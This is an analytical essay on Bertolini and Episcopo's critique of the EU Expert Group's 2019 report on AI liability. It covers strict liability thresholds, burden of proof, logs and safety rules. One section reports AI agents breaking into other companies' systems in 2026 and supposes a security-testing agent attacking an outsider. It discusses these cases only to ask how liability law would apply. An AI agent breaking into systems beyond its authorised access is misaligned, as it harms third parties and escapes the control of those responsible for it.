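# Bertolini and Episcopo's critique of the EU Expert Group report on AI liability

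## The 2019 report and the article that criticised it

The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies' *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2019) makes proposals to the European Commission on how the law should compensate people harmed by artificial intelligence (AI) and other new digital technologies. In July 2021 two private lawyers working in Pisa published a reply, *The Expert Group's Report on Liability for Artificial Intelligence*. Bertolini and Episcopo (2021) accepted much of the Report's account of existing law but objected to seven features of its proposals. Their main objection is that the Report treats technologies with little in common as one legal subject. They want the European Union to write separate rules for each kind of application.

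To see what is in dispute, suppose that a courier company's delivery robot swerves on the pavement, hits a pedestrian and breaks her leg. The company bought the robot from a manufacturer, and another firm supplies the robot's maps and software updates. Nobody can tell why it swerved. A sensor may have failed, the last update may have contained an error, the map may have been wrong, or someone may have hacked the system. The pedestrian wants someone to pay for her treatment and lost wages.

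A claimant must first show a loss that the law compensates, which lawyers call damage. A broken leg or a smashed phone counts everywhere in Europe. Losing the data on the phone might not count, because some legal systems limit property to physical objects.

She must then prove causation, the link between her harm and something for which the defendant is responsible. It is clear that the robot hit her but not why it swerved, and the reason may determine whether she should sue the courier company, the manufacturer or the firm that provides the updates. The Expert Group gives the example of a smoke detector that fails to sound in a fire. Bad wiring is visible, but an error in the built-in software can be found only if an expert analyses the code and how it works with the hardware. The search costs even more if the system has kept learning from new data since its release, and the victim has to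 start paying for it before she knows whether she will win.

Fault is a failing in someone's conduct. The courier company would be at fault, for example, if it had sent the robot out into a storm that everyone expected. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, whether or not anyone was careless. The burden of proof decides which side loses if a fact such as fault or a defect stays unproven. It normally rests on the victim, and how much proof is needed varies by country. Most continental courts require near certainty, or at least a high degree of probability, while common law courts accept any probability above 50%. A court can lighten the burden through a rebuttable presumption, assuming the fact until the other side disproves it.

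How much the pedestrian has to prove depends on the kind of liability she can invoke. Under fault-based liability she must show what care the situation required of the courier company, that the company fell short of it, and that this caused her injury. If the swerve cannot be explained, a fault-based claim will usually fail. Under strict liability she must show that the risk the legislator had in mind has come about, and the company pays even if it did everything right. European legislators have used strict liability since the nineteenth century for risks such as trains, motor vehicles and power lines, often with a cap on compensation. Some motor vehicle statutes require only that the car was "involved" in the accident.

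Vicarious liability makes one person liable for harm that another causes while carrying out the first person's tasks. If a human courier had knocked the pedestrian down, some countries would hold the employer liable without further conditions. German law would excuse an employer that proved it had chosen and supervised the courier carefully. The Expert Group considered whether the same rules should apply when a machine does the courier's job.

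The party that pays first may not bear the final loss. If the courier company compensates the pedestrian and a faulty update turns out to have caused the swerve, the company can bring a claim, known as recourse, to get some or all of the money back from the firm responsible.

### The law in 2019

When the Expert Group began its work, hardly any Member State had liability rules specific to AI. The exceptions were countries that already allowed automated vehicles on their roads, and even there the legislator had often only confirmed that the ordinary traffic rules applied. Everything else fell under general national law, so the pedestrian's prospects depended on the country where the robot hit her. In France she could have sued the courier company, because French law makes the keeper of a thing strictly liable for the harm it does. Italy and Croatia, among others, have a general rule on dangerous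 activities, so her case there would have depended on whether the court considered a pavement robot dangerous. A court in Bulgaria or Hungary would have presumed fault, while in many other countries she would have had to prove it.

Contract law was little help to her because she was a passer-by with no connection to the courier company or its customers. A customer might have had a contractual claim. Germany, Austria and Greece let some contracts protect outsiders too, but only those foreseeably close to one of the parties, such as family members or guests.

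EU law had harmonised only a few parts of this field, including compensation for data protection breaches and competition law infringements, and compulsory motor insurance (though not liability for the accidents themselves). The main harmonising measure was the Product Liability Directive of 1985, which a revised directive replaced in 2024. Under the 1985 directive, a producer is strictly liable if a defect in its product causes death, personal injury or damage to consumer property. The victim must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them.

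The 1985 Product Liability Directive was designed for physical objects that leave the factory finished and pass out of their maker's control. The Expert Group listed the ways in which a delivery robot fits that description poorly. It was unclear whether software counted as a product. The directive tied liability to the moment the producer put the product into circulation, which excluded claims over anything a later update added. It also imposed no duty to monitor products after sale. Most Member States allowed the development risk defence, by which a producer escapes liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time of release could not have revealed the defect. The Expert Group expected producers to rely on that defence far more often with self-learning machines.

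### The Expert Group and its diagnosis

The Commission set up the Expert Group in March 2018 with two formations. The Product Liability Directive formation advised on how the 1985 directive applied to traditional and new products. The New Technologies Formation, which wrote the Report that Bertolini and Episcopo criticise, had a looser brief. The Commission asked it to help develop "principles that can serve as guidelines" for adapting EU and national law, according to the official wording reproduced in *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini 2020). Draft legislation was still some way off. The Commission also limited the recommendations to non-contractual liability and told the experts to leave aside product safety rules and technical standards.

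The formation had 16 members from eleven countries then in the EU. They met ten times between June 2018 and May 2019. They compared national laws and worked through use cases with technical experts: autonomous cars, smart homes, blockchain, healthcare applications, algorithmic decisions in finance and other sectors, and drones. The Commission published the Report on 21 November 2019, according to the law firm blog Inside Privacy, and the Publications Office of the EU keeps the official copy. The Report is not binding and, according to its opening pages, reflects only the views of the experts who wrote it.

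The experts found that national liability law gives victims of the new technologies "at least basic protection", but they named seven features that can make a justified claim fail. Four concern how hard such systems are to understand and predict: complexity, opacity, autonomy and limited predictability. The other three are openness (the system needs updates and connections to other systems throughout its life), dependence on outside data, and vulnerability to attack. The experts conceded that each change may be gradual, but considered the combined effect disruptive.

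In their view, the existing rules can place the loss on the wrong party. The owner of an ordinary car decides when and how to drive it and when to have it repaired. The owner of an autonomous car enters a destination, while the producer's algorithms determine the route and speed and the producer handles maintenance, so the producer may be the better person to hold liable. The rules may also treat similar cases differently. If a hospital's surgical robot malfunctions in a way nobody could have foreseen, the hospital might owe the patient nothing, although under national rules on vicarious liability it would have had to pay for a comparable error by a human surgeon. A victim with a legally sound claim may also find it too expensive to pursue.

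The Expert Group recommended adjusting the existing regimes while keeping their basic structure. It also said that no single solution could suit the full range of risks, and Bertolini and Episcopo later used this remark to criticise the group's report.

### The 34 findings in outline

The Report summarises its recommendations in 34 numbered key findings. The first four describe the problem. Findings 5 to 7 allow fault-based, strict and contractual liability to continue to coexist. Most of the rest concern the producer and the operator, which is the Report's term for the person who controls the risk of running a technology and benefits from running it.

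| Who is liable | On what basis | Help for the victim |
|---|---|---|
| Operator of a technology that may typically cause significant harm, for example in public spaces (9–12) | Strict liability | No need to prove fault |
| Operator of any technology (16) | Fault in choosing, monitoring or maintaining it | The burden of proving fault shifts to the defendant if proof is disproportionately difficult and costly (27) |
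| Operator who uses autonomous technology in place of a human helper (18–19) | Vicarious liability, as national law provides for human helpers | The machine has to perform as well as a human, or as well as comparable machines once these do better |
| Producer (13–15, 17) | Strict liability for defects, including later ones if the producer still controls the updates; fault-based liability for poor monitoring | The burden of proving the defect shifts if proof is disproportionately difficult or costly |
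| Firms that jointly supply one commercial and technological unit (29–31) | Each is liable to the victim for the whole loss | The victim must show that some element of the unit caused the harm, but not which one |

Other findings help victims with proof in all of these categories. Producers should, where appropriate, build in a way to record what the technology does. If the record is missing or the victim cannot get reasonable access to it, the court presumes the fact that the record would have settled (20–23). Breach of a safety rule shifts the burden of proving causation, fault or defect (24). Otherwise the victim must still prove what caused her harm, although courts may ease that burden after weighing six factors, such as the likelihood that the technology contributed (25–26). The remaining findings cover damage to data (32) and victims who contributed to their own injury (28). They also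 state that machines do not need legal personality (8) and give compulsory insurance and compensation funds a supporting role (33–34).

This suggests that the pedestrian should claim first from the courier company. The Expert Group names delivery robots among the candidates for strict liability. In one of its examples, a transport robot runs out of a factory into the street and hits a passer-by, who should be able to claim from the factory without proving anyone's fault. The courier company would be liable in the same way if it had more control over the robot's risks than the firm supplying the updates, and it could then seek recourse from the manufacturer.

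### The article of 2021

Cambridge University Press published Bertolini and Episcopo's assessment online on 1 July 2021, and it appeared in volume 12, issue 3 of the European Journal of Risk Regulation (2021). Andrea Bertolini was then assistant professor of private law at the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna in Pisa and director of the European Centre of Excellence on the Regulation of Robotics and Artificial Intelligence. Francesca Episcopo was a postdoctoral fellow in private law at the University of Pisa and a junior fellow of the same centre. Episcopo was mainly responsible for the introduction, one or the other for each of the seven objections, and both for the conclusions.

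1. "Artificial intelligence and other emerging technologies" is too diverse a category for one set of rules (Bertolini).
2. The division into high-risk and low-risk applications leaves people uncertain which kind of liability they face (Bertolini).
3. The Report relies mainly on rules of evidence where the rules of liability themselves need reform (Episcopo).
4. It gives safety rules a questionable role in liability claims (Bertolini).
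5. It leaves unclear how the operator's liability fits together with the producer's under the 1985 Product Liability Directive (Episcopo).
6. It excludes legal personality for machines in terms that are too general (Bertolini).
7. It pays too little attention to the limits of compulsory insurance and to the uses of no-fault compensation funds (Episcopo).

The tone is less hostile than the list suggests. Bertolini and Episcopo call the Report an important analysis, welcome many of its criticisms of existing law, and add in a footnote that their approach does not exclude the Report's validity or scientific merit. They judge the proposals by what they take to be the Report's main objective, which is to allocate the damage caused by new technologies fairly and efficiently.

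Much of the article's argument had appeared a year earlier in a study that Bertolini completed in July 2020 for the European Parliament's Committee on Legal Affairs. The study spends a dozen pages on the Report, and the article cites it in almost every section. The study listed five objections. It also discussed safety rules and insurance, but only the article counts these as separate objections. The study also develops an alternative, the risk-management approach, and applies it to industrial robots, automated driving, medical AI and drones. The article gives this approach little more than its closing sentence, so anyone who wants to judge what Bertolini and Episcopo would put in the Report's place has to read both texts. Bertolini has since written a second study with the same title for the same committee, Bertolini (2025).

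The article makes a legal and economic argument and contains no new data. Its main empirical support is a 2018 evaluation of the 1985 directive by the consultancies Ernst & Young, Technopolis and VVA, which Bertolini and Episcopo cite to show that litigation is concentrated in cases involving simple products, large losses and sophisticated parties. They predict from incentives that victims will drop small claims because technical experts cost too much. This is plausible, but they do not measure how many claims would be dropped. The Report also relies on reasoning, from a comparison of national laws and from 27 short illustrations, most of them hypothetical.

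## Deciding which technologies a rule covers and when liability is strict

A legislator who wants to help the pedestrian must first decide whether the rule should cover pavement robots, all robots, or everything that runs on AI. The Expert Group's subject, "artificial intelligence and other emerging digital technologies", was wider still and included blockchain and internet-connected household devices. Bertolini and Episcopo argue that this grouping is not a usable legal category.

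One reason is that people call a technology AI while it is new and stop once it works reliably, so the coverage of a law that relied on the word would change without an amendment. The technologies also share no defining property, not even autonomy. Designers of robotic prostheses do not want it, because the limb should do exactly what its wearer intends, while vacuum cleaners and expert systems both have some autonomy, but in very different degrees. The setting matters too, since a trading system on a capital market raises different concerns from software that advises doctors.

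Bertolini and Episcopo would take one class of applications at a time and ask how it works, where people use it and whose rights it affects. They would base the liability rule on the answers, and on whether insurers offer cover, how large the losses might be (and so whether to cap damages), and whether victims can have a single entry point, meaning one party whom they can all sue first. National law already has separate rules for medical malpractice, traffic accidents, financial intermediaries, animals and nuclear plants, and a doctor and a broker do not need the same regime just because both use AI.

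Their precedents are weaker than they suggest. The drone regulations they cite deal with aviation safety and compulsory insurance, and leave liability for a crash largely to national law. They also cite British and German law on autonomous vehicles. The British statute of 2018 fits their argument, because it makes the insurer liable for accidents that an automated vehicle causes. The German example counts against it, because legislators there, as the Expert Group noted, deliberately left the strict liability of a vehicle's keeper unchanged, so one rule covers cars with and without a human driver.

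Bertolini and Episcopo argue that the Report rejects a single solution, in finding 4 and again on page 36, but then contradicts itself, because the Expert Group never went through the technologies class by class and only distinguished high risk from low risk. This criticism is only partly fair. Page 36 describes a range of tools, from strict liability to added duties of care and easier proof, and makes the choice among them depend on several factors. The Expert Group even suggested a rule for one class of applications, highly automated cars, for which the legislator could name the provider running the system as the liable operator. But the findings do sort cases by risk and by the defendant's role, and most of the findings apply to any emerging digital technology.

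This preference follows from the principle in Finding 5 that comparable risks should be subject to similar liability rules. Members of the Expert Group later argued for this principle in a paper for the European Law Institute. In *Response of the European Law Institute to the Public Consultation on Civil Liability*, Koch, Borghetti and colleagues (2022) ask why someone hit by a self-driving car should obtain compensation more easily than someone hit by an ordinary one. They accept that there may be a good reason, but want the legislator to state it. This demand applies equally to rules for single classes and to a special rule for AI as a whole.

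Separate rules for each technology would also create borderline cases. A self-driving hospital trolley that crosses a public car park might count as a medical device, an industrial vehicle or a delivery robot. If the legislator defines classes by visible features such as weight or the ability to fly, a buyer can usually check the category in advance, which is easier than predicting what a court will call "significant harm". This approach works less well for software without a fixed function. One language model can summarise a patient's notes, trade shares and order groceries, and its supplier may not know which use a customer intends. A technology that fits no class would stay under national law, which Bertolini and Episcopo accept because they think many low-risk applications need no new rule.

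### Where strict liability would begin

Under finding 9, strict liability is appropriate if, "for example", a technology operates in non-private environments and may typically cause significant harm. According to a footnote, significance depends on how frequent and severe the harm could be. Novelty alone does not justify strict liability, and in line with finding 5, the Expert Group wanted the harm to be comparable to that of activities already subject to it.

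For the time being, the experts mainly had in mind vehicles, drones and other machines that move in public spaces, especially those above a certain weight and speed. Smart home appliances would typically be excluded. Stationary surgical and industrial robots might be excluded too, because they work in confined places and endanger few people, and those people have other protection. Patients have a contract with the hospital, and factory staff have workers' compensation.

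Every operator, whether or not it is strictly liable, would have to choose, monitor and maintain its system with care (finding 16). In one example, an airline buys a plane whose autopilot software can cause a crash in very rare circumstances unless the pilot disables it. The airline must study the feature and train its pilots, and is at fault if it does not.

Finding 18 adds vicarious liability for machines that replace human helpers. In Illustration 12, the Expert Group applies it to the surgical robot with the unforeseeable malfunction. The hospital would be liable even though it had met every duty of care. A victim whose case falls below the threshold for strict liability therefore does not always need to show that someone was careless.

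A machine's performance still has to fall short of some standard. If a robot's cut is twice as long as a human surgeon's would have been, the experts see no difficulty in finding that it fell short. If the cut is shorter than a surgeon's but longer than the best robots would make, the court must ask whether the hospital should have bought a better robot, as it would with an X-ray machine. The experts leaned towards this test but reached no final conclusion.

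### Vague limits and missing data

Bertolini and Episcopo call the definition of high risk circular because it refers to the severity and frequency of harm without stating how severe or frequent the harm must be. "Vague" would be more accurate. The Principles of European Tort Law (PETL), a model text by a group of scholars, also measure the gravity of a danger by the seriousness and likelihood of the damage. The scholars agreed on this formula, but according to *Strict Liability in the PETL*, their views on strict liability diverged so strongly that they excluded "matters of common usage", and the Principles now omit many activities for which most European countries impose strict liability.

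Bertolini and Episcopo worry that an operator could not tell in advance which kind of liability it faced, because judges would decide after the accident, perhaps differently in each Member State. They compare this to the Learned Hand formula, a test of negligence named after an American judge. Under the standard formula, a defendant is negligent if it omits a precaution whose cost (B) is less than the probability of an accident without it (P) multiplied by the loss if the accident happens (L). Footnote 29 of the article mistakenly reverses the inequality, so that liability arises when B is greater than P × L.

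Suppose that a €50 sensor would prevent an accident that has a 1% probability and would cost €20,000. P × L is €200.

| Test | Comparison | Result if the operator omits the sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: B < P × L | €50 is less than €200 | Negligent |
| As printed: B > P × L | €50 is not greater than €200 | Not liable |

Under the inequality as printed, an operator would be excused for declining to spend €50 to prevent €200 of expected harm, but at fault for declining to spend €500 to prevent the same harm. The reversed sign does not affect the paper's point about uncertainty, which concerns the numbers. If the loss would be €20,000, a €50 sensor is worth buying only if the probability of that loss exceeds 0.25%. An operator whose engineers estimate the probability at between 0.1% and 1% cannot know whether a court will later find that it should have bought the sensor.

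The comparison also fails because an operator in doubt about the Hand test can buy the sensor and avoid being found negligent, whereas no amount of care would move it from strict to fault-based liability. But doubt about the regime need not make the operator less careful. Li, Faure and Havu (2022), in *Liability Rules for AI-Related Harm*, explain that in economic models either regime can induce the right precautions, provided courts set the required standard of care correctly. The regimes differ over who bears the losses from accidents that happen despite proper care. Uncertainty about the threshold would therefore mainly affect insurance, prices and how much the operator uses the technology.

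Even a precise threshold would need data, which Bertolini and Episcopo say is often scarce because updates change products after release and specialist firms adapt industrial robots to each customer. The Expert Group has a partial answer for moving machines, since a legislator can judge the danger of a heavy object at speed without waiting for accident statistics, but it has no similar answer for software. Class-by-class rules need the same information, though, because Bertolini and Episcopo want them to reflect the size and severity of possible damage.

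### Small harms

A threshold of significant harm means that people with smaller losses must prove fault or find another basis for a claim. Bertolini and Episcopo see no reason for this. They list other grounds for strict liability: giving victims one obvious party to sue, making small claims worth bringing, preventing firms from passing their costs to others, reflecting the technology's social value, and setting the right overall incentives. The Expert Group considers several of these elsewhere in the Report, but bases its threshold mainly on risk.

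The economic case for a threshold concerns how often people engage in an activity. Suppose a careful drone flight earns a company €5 but causes €8 of expected harm to bystanders. Under fault-based liability the company flies, because it does not pay for accidents that happen despite proper care. Under strict liability it would lose €3 per flight, so it does not fly. Li and colleagues consider this extra deterrent worthwhile where an activity can cause severe harm. Elsewhere, they argue, it would achieve little and might discourage useful activities. They would hold the person who decides on the use of an AI system strictly liable only if significant harm is possible and that person has substantial control.

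Fairness to defendants also supports tying strict liability to unusual danger. Strict liability makes even careful people pay, and unusual danger is a reason to treat them so harshly. Koch and colleagues add that as safety law defines proper conduct more precisely, fault becomes easier to prove and there is less need to depart from fault-based liability.

These arguments depend on victims suing. If an injured person drops a €300 claim because hiring an expert would cost more, fault-based liability neither compensates the victim nor deters the defendant. The objection is strong here, but strict liability would solve only part of the problem, since the victim would still have to prove what caused the harm. A risk threshold is also compatible with separate rules, because a legislator could use risk to decide which classes to regulate first and then write a rule for each. Li and colleagues, who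 cite Bertolini and Episcopo, also want a sector-by-sector approach to the liability of those who use AI systems.

### Three cases outside the public street

Bertolini and Episcopo find three criteria behind the Report's examples: whether the technology operates in public, whether it moves autonomously, and whether victims have other sources of compensation. They welcome the third and reject the first two. They argue that movement is a poor guide to danger because a person may steer a machine remotely, only supervise it, or leave it to run by itself, and the type of control can matter more than the machine's speed.

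Bertolini and Episcopo challenge the criterion of public space with the example of a smart home device that burns down a house and kills the occupants and their guests, who never agreed to the risk. The harm is as grave as in a street accident, but the Report would typically not apply strict operator liability. If a defect caused the fire, however, the producer would be strictly liable under findings 13 and 14, even if the defect came from a later update that the producer controlled. A householder who ignored a safety warning might be at fault. If there was no defect and no fault, the victims would go without compensation.

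Removing the public-space criterion would only partly close that gap. The strictly liable operator might be the householder, who would then have to compensate the guests for a fire that nobody could have prevented, while the householder's own family would gain little. The result would be better if the operator were a firm that ran the device remotely, which finding 11 allows where the firm has more control.

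Software can also do severe harm without moving, for example by misreading a scan. The Report offers more here than the criticism suggests. If the software does a human specialist's job, the reasoning of Illustration 12 would make the hospital liable for it even without a breach of care. If it only advises a doctor who makes the decision, it is less clear that it replaces a human helper. The hospital's liability would also depend on national law, because finding 18 extends each country's existing rule on liability for helpers, including any excuse for an employer that chose its helper carefully. Patients may then have to rely on their contract.

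Bertolini and Episcopo concede in a footnote that the Expert Group recognised the dangers of software, citing finding 16 at pages 42–43 of the Report. Those pages in fact contain finding 13, which makes producers strictly liable for defects whether the product is tangible or digital. Losses from high-frequency trading, their other software example, are usually pure economic loss, meaning loss of money without injury or damage to property. Strict liability typically does not cover such loss, and dropping the movement criterion would not change that.

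The third case is a mobile robot that never leaves a restricted area of a factory. Bertolini and Episcopo ask whether it would count as high-risk merely because it moves, which might push factories towards fixed robots even where mobile ones are more useful. The Report exempts "merely stationary" robots and does not mention mobile ones that stay inside. Its reasoning suggests that these would not be high-risk either, since the area is confined, few people are exposed and the staff have workers' compensation. If the robot escapes and hits a passer-by, as in Illustration 6, strict liability should apply. A visiting lorry driver hit on the factory floor would be a hard case, because the factory's compensation scheme for its own staff might not cover the driver. The worry about incentives is sound if both kinds of robot are equally dangerous, but if mobile robots cause more accidents, strict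 liability should make them more expensive to use.

### Replacing the standard with a list

The European Parliament tried to remove the uncertainty with a draft regulation, included in its resolution of 20 October 2020. An annex would list all high-risk AI systems, and the Commission would review it at least every six months. Operators of listed systems would be strictly liable, while operators of all other AI systems would be liable for fault, which the court would presume.

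Bertolini and Episcopo reply that a complete list makes the definition of high risk superfluous. They also doubt that the list helps with systems it omits. Diagnostic software missing from the list would come under the special fault rule if it was an "AI system", and under ordinary national law if it was not. With a broad definition of AI, a doctor might learn only in court which rule applied. The list therefore answers the objection to the high-risk threshold but not the objection to using "AI system" as a legal category. Li and colleagues observe that the resolution did not specify which systems were high-risk either. The resolution never became law. The Commission's AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022 and withdrawn in 2025, dealt with fault-based claims and would not have introduced strict liability.

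The EU now has a list of high-risk systems in the AI Act of 2024, its general law on the safety of AI. The list covers AI that serves as a safety component of a regulated product and AI for sensitive uses named in Annex III, such as recruitment. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, an amendment adopted in May 2026 postponed the rules for both groups, partly because technical standards were late. The rules for Annex III uses will apply from 2 December 2027 and those for regulated products from 2 August 2028.

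The Annex III list determines which safety obligations apply, and gives injured people no claim to compensation. Using it as a threshold for strict liability would be a large step because, as Li and colleagues point out, the law has traditionally treated only a very small group of things as high-risk, such as dangerous chemicals and nuclear power plants. Many uses are listed because they threaten fundamental rights. A recruitment program may discriminate without injuring anyone physically, and strict liability could make an employer compensate an applicant whom the program had rejected for good reason. Wendehorst, a law professor who served on the Expert Group, argues that the AI Act's safety rules would need several changes before they could be the "backbone" of liability for such harm.

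### AI agents that break into other systems

In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the Commission was looking into hacks by agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic.

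A threshold based on weight, speed and public streets does not cover computer break-ins. Finding 9 is worded more broadly, since it gives its conditions only as an example, and a court might treat the internet as a non-private environment. Even then, the victim could recover little. The Expert Group wanted new strict liability rules to cover the same kinds of loss as existing rules for comparable risks, which may exclude pure economic loss. Much of the cost of a break-in, such as investigating it and securing the system again, may fall into that category.

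Other parts of the Report fit general-purpose agents better. A company that leaves an agent unmonitored may breach its duty of care under finding 16. If the company uses the agent for security testing that an employee would otherwise do, and the agent attacks an outsider, finding 18 would make the company liable as it would be for the employee. Separate rules for each class of technology would have helped only if the legislator had foreseen this class, and in 2021 few people would have listed general-purpose agents alongside drones and medical software.

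The incidents have reopened the question of scope. Stanciuc reports that in an October 2026 debate in the European Parliament, Socialist and Green members called for a new liability law. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants it to cover the testing and development of AI as well. The centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Such a framework would define the systems it covers by what they can do, regardless of whether they move or where they operate. A developer could test for the ability before release and know which rule applied, if the law specified the test and the passing score.

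## Deciding what an injured person must prove

Under strict liability the pedestrian does not have to prove that the courier company was careless, but she must still prove what caused her injury. If she sues the manufacturer, she must also prove a defect. The Expert Group left this burden with victims in principle and proposed several ways to lighten it. Bertolini and Episcopo agree that producers and operators hold information that victims lack. They object to the remedy because they think the legislator should change the conditions of liability and not merely the rules of evidence.

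### What caused the harm

Under finding 25, the victim must prove causation, but finding 26 allows courts to ease that burden after weighing factors such as whether the technology had a known defect, how well its processes can be traced afterwards, and how serious the harm is.

Courts already take shortcuts of this kind, and the Expert Group gives several examples. In an 1863 English case, a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse onto a passer-by, who did not have to prove negligence because barrels do not normally fall out of carefully run warehouses. German courts presume that a grave medical error caused a patient's decline if errors of that type can cause such harm. In 2017 the Court of Justice of the EU accepted a far-reaching French presumption about vaccine damage, but only because the presumption did not fully reverse the burden of proof, which the 1985 Product Liability Directive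 would have forbidden.

Illustration 19 closely resembles the pedestrian's case. A retailer's delivery robot injures someone on the street, and several explanations remain possible. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 25% chance the cause was an original defect, a 20% chance it was a missed update, and a 15% chance it was overloading by an employee. The rest are a hacker (15%), teenagers who jumped on the robot (15%) and a falling roof tile (10%). No single explanation is more likely than not, but the first three, which a court might attribute to the retailer, add up to 60%. The court could then require the retailer to prove that none of those three caused the accident.

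How much finding 26 helps depends on the country. If the retailer is liable for all three causes, a common law court could find against it on a 60% probability even without finding 26, but a continental court that demands near certainty would dismiss the claim.

It is also unclear whether 60% would be enough. The Expert Group gives 50% as an example threshold, but in its illustration the retailer's causes must be "significantly" more likely than the others. Bertolini and Episcopo expect Member States to differ on when the burden shifts and on what a defendant must show to escape liability, which would leave the law fragmented. They see no reason the EU could not legislate on evidence where it is closely tied to liability.

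The objection fits finding 26. The experts declined to promote any specific measure on causation because they feared interfering with national procedure, and they offered their factors as guidance. On fault, they wanted a "clear rule" that would make national laws converge, but they did not say who should enact it.

### Defect and fault

Once the victim has proved that the technology caused the harm, findings 15 and 27 can shift the burden of proof on defect or fault to the defendant, because the defendant may find the relevant facts much easier to prove. Fault can be especially hard to establish where no statute or regulation defines proper conduct. The victim must first persuade the court what care the situation required, and then show that the defendant fell short of it.

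The burden of proving a defect shifts if proof involves "disproportionate difficulties or costs". Bertolini and Episcopo call this condition vague. The cost of proof could be disproportionate to the loss, to the victim's means, or to what the defendant would have to spend to prove the opposite, and the findings do not specify which. Finding 27 also refers to difficulties "and" costs, so a strict court might require both before reversing the burden of proving fault.

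Their second objection, which is valid, is that a victim relieved of proving one element may still have to prove another. Suppose a court reverses the burden of proving defect and the manufacturer cannot show that the delivery robot was sound. The court then presumes a defect, but nobody has identified it, and the pedestrian can hardly prove that an unidentified defect made the robot swerve. The Expert Group noticed this gap and wanted victims to have help proving causation too, but only through the discretionary factors of finding 26. Bertolini and Episcopo considered whether the reversal might cover both elements automatically and found that reading less plausible.

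Bertolini and Episcopo suggest that the law may need to presume both the defect and the causal link. The producer or operator could rebut the presumption with further information or a different interpretation of the data. Whether a technology needed such a rule would depend on the study of its class of applications. They do not say what the claimant would still have to prove. The claimant should at least have to prove that the manufacturer's robot was involved, since otherwise the owner of a damaged bicycle could sue any robot manufacturer.

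### A claim for €900

The difference matters for small losses. In an invented example, a robot mower leaves its owner's garden and wrecks a neighbour's bicycle worth €900, and nobody knows why. An expert would charge €1,500 to examine the mower, and whoever loses the case pays that fee. Ignoring other costs, the expected value of suing is the chance of winning multiplied by €900, minus the chance of losing multiplied by €1,500.

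| Chance of winning | Expected compensation | Expected cost of the expert | Value of suing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | €450 | €750 | −€300 |
| 62.5% | €562.50 | €562.50 | €0 |
| 90% | €810 | €150 | €660 |

If the neighbour must prove the defect and has a 50% chance of doing so, it is rational to drop the claim, but a presumption that raises the chance to 90% makes the claim worth bringing. With a loss of €90,000, the neighbour would sue either way, which is why Bertolini and Episcopo concentrate on small claims.

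The rule on costs matters as much as the presumption. If each side had to pay for its own expert, a neighbour with a €900 claim who needed one would end up €600 worse off even after winning. The presumption could also force the manufacturer of a sound mower to spend €1,500 to defeat that claim. Unless the manufacturer can recover that sum from the neighbour, paying the claim is cheaper, and buyers of mowers will eventually bear the cost.

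Finding 15 might well cover this neighbour, because the mower plainly caused the damage and an expert's fee well above the loss looks like a disproportionate cost. So the dispute is mainly about whether relief should be automatic or decided by the court in each case.

Case-by-case relief is less useful because the neighbour has to decide whether to sue before knowing if the court will grant it. But even uncertain relief can make suing worthwhile. If the chance of winning is 90% with relief and 50% without it, the neighbour breaks even when the chance of obtaining relief is about 31%. A cautious person would want better odds, and a few published decisions on small claims might provide them. Bertolini and Episcopo are right that a vague trigger for relief discourages claims, but a consistent line of court decisions could remove much of the problem.

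### Missing logs and logs that nobody can read

Digital systems can record what they do, and the Expert Group wanted to use this to help victims. Producers would have to build in logging if an accident could not normally be explained without the data and the costs and side effects were proportionate. Self-driving cars would need logging because accidents are frequent and severe and the equipment costs little compared with the car. Talking dolls would be exempt because their logs would include recordings of children's conversations.

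In Illustration 16, two self-driving cars collide, injuring B, who is in one of them. The cars would normally have exchanged signals to determine which should enter the lane first. A, who owns the other car, refuses to hand over its data. The court therefore presumes that A's car signalled B's car to go first and then went first itself. The court would presume the same if A's car had never recorded the exchange, but A could then recover the compensation from the car's producer.

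Bertolini and Episcopo point out that A can avoid the presumption by handing over the data. B must then find the relevant seconds in the log and have an engineer interpret them. The cost may deter many people from pursuing small claims, and the firms responsible would then avoid paying for the harm.

The Expert Group considered this difficulty. Victims would receive the data in a readable format, and a court could consider who is able to interpret it when deciding whether to ease the burden of proving causation. An insurer that had compensated the victim would also have access to the logs, and insurers handle enough accidents to employ people who can read them. These measures would help B, whose injury probably justifies hiring an expert anyway. They would do less for someone with an uninsured bicycle, since a layperson may not understand the data even in a readable format.

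### Breach of a safety rule

Finding 24 reverses the burden of proof only if the broken safety rule was meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. In Illustration 18, someone hacks a home Wi-Fi network in a way typical of security gaps in connected household devices. The victim shows that an internet-connected kettle did not comply with a cybersecurity rule. The kettle's producer must then prove that a different device caused the damage.

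The victim must first discover the breach. Bertolini and Episcopo consider it unrealistic to expect a private claimant to pay for tests like those used in certification, which smaller firms often find too expensive even for their own products. Whether they are right depends on the rule that was breached. If it forbids giving every kettle the same factory password, the instruction leaflet may be enough to prove a breach. If it requires the software to withstand known attacks, the victim needs a security laboratory to test it, unless an authority has already tested the model.

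They also suspect the experts of confusing safety law with liability law. A product must comply with safety rules before it can be sold in the EU, but compliance does not protect its producer from liability. This suspicion is unfounded. The experts considered a presumption in favour of firms that comply with safety rules and rejected it (Report, p. 49), partly because firms must react to new threats faster than any rule-maker can.

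Bertolini and Episcopo propose that breaching a mandatory rule should be enough for liability "without further enquiries". Taken literally, this goes too far, because a producer whose kettle breached such a rule would have to pay even if it could prove that a hacker had got in through another company's light bulb. The proposal makes more sense if a breach conclusively proves defect or fault but the producer can still dispute causation.

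Their last objection concerns the meaning of "safety rules". European standardisation bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request. Firms may choose whether to follow these standards, but products that comply with them are presumed to meet the legal requirements. If departing from a standard counted as a breach under finding 24, firms would have to follow it to avoid the reversal of the burden of proof, and the standard would no longer be voluntary.

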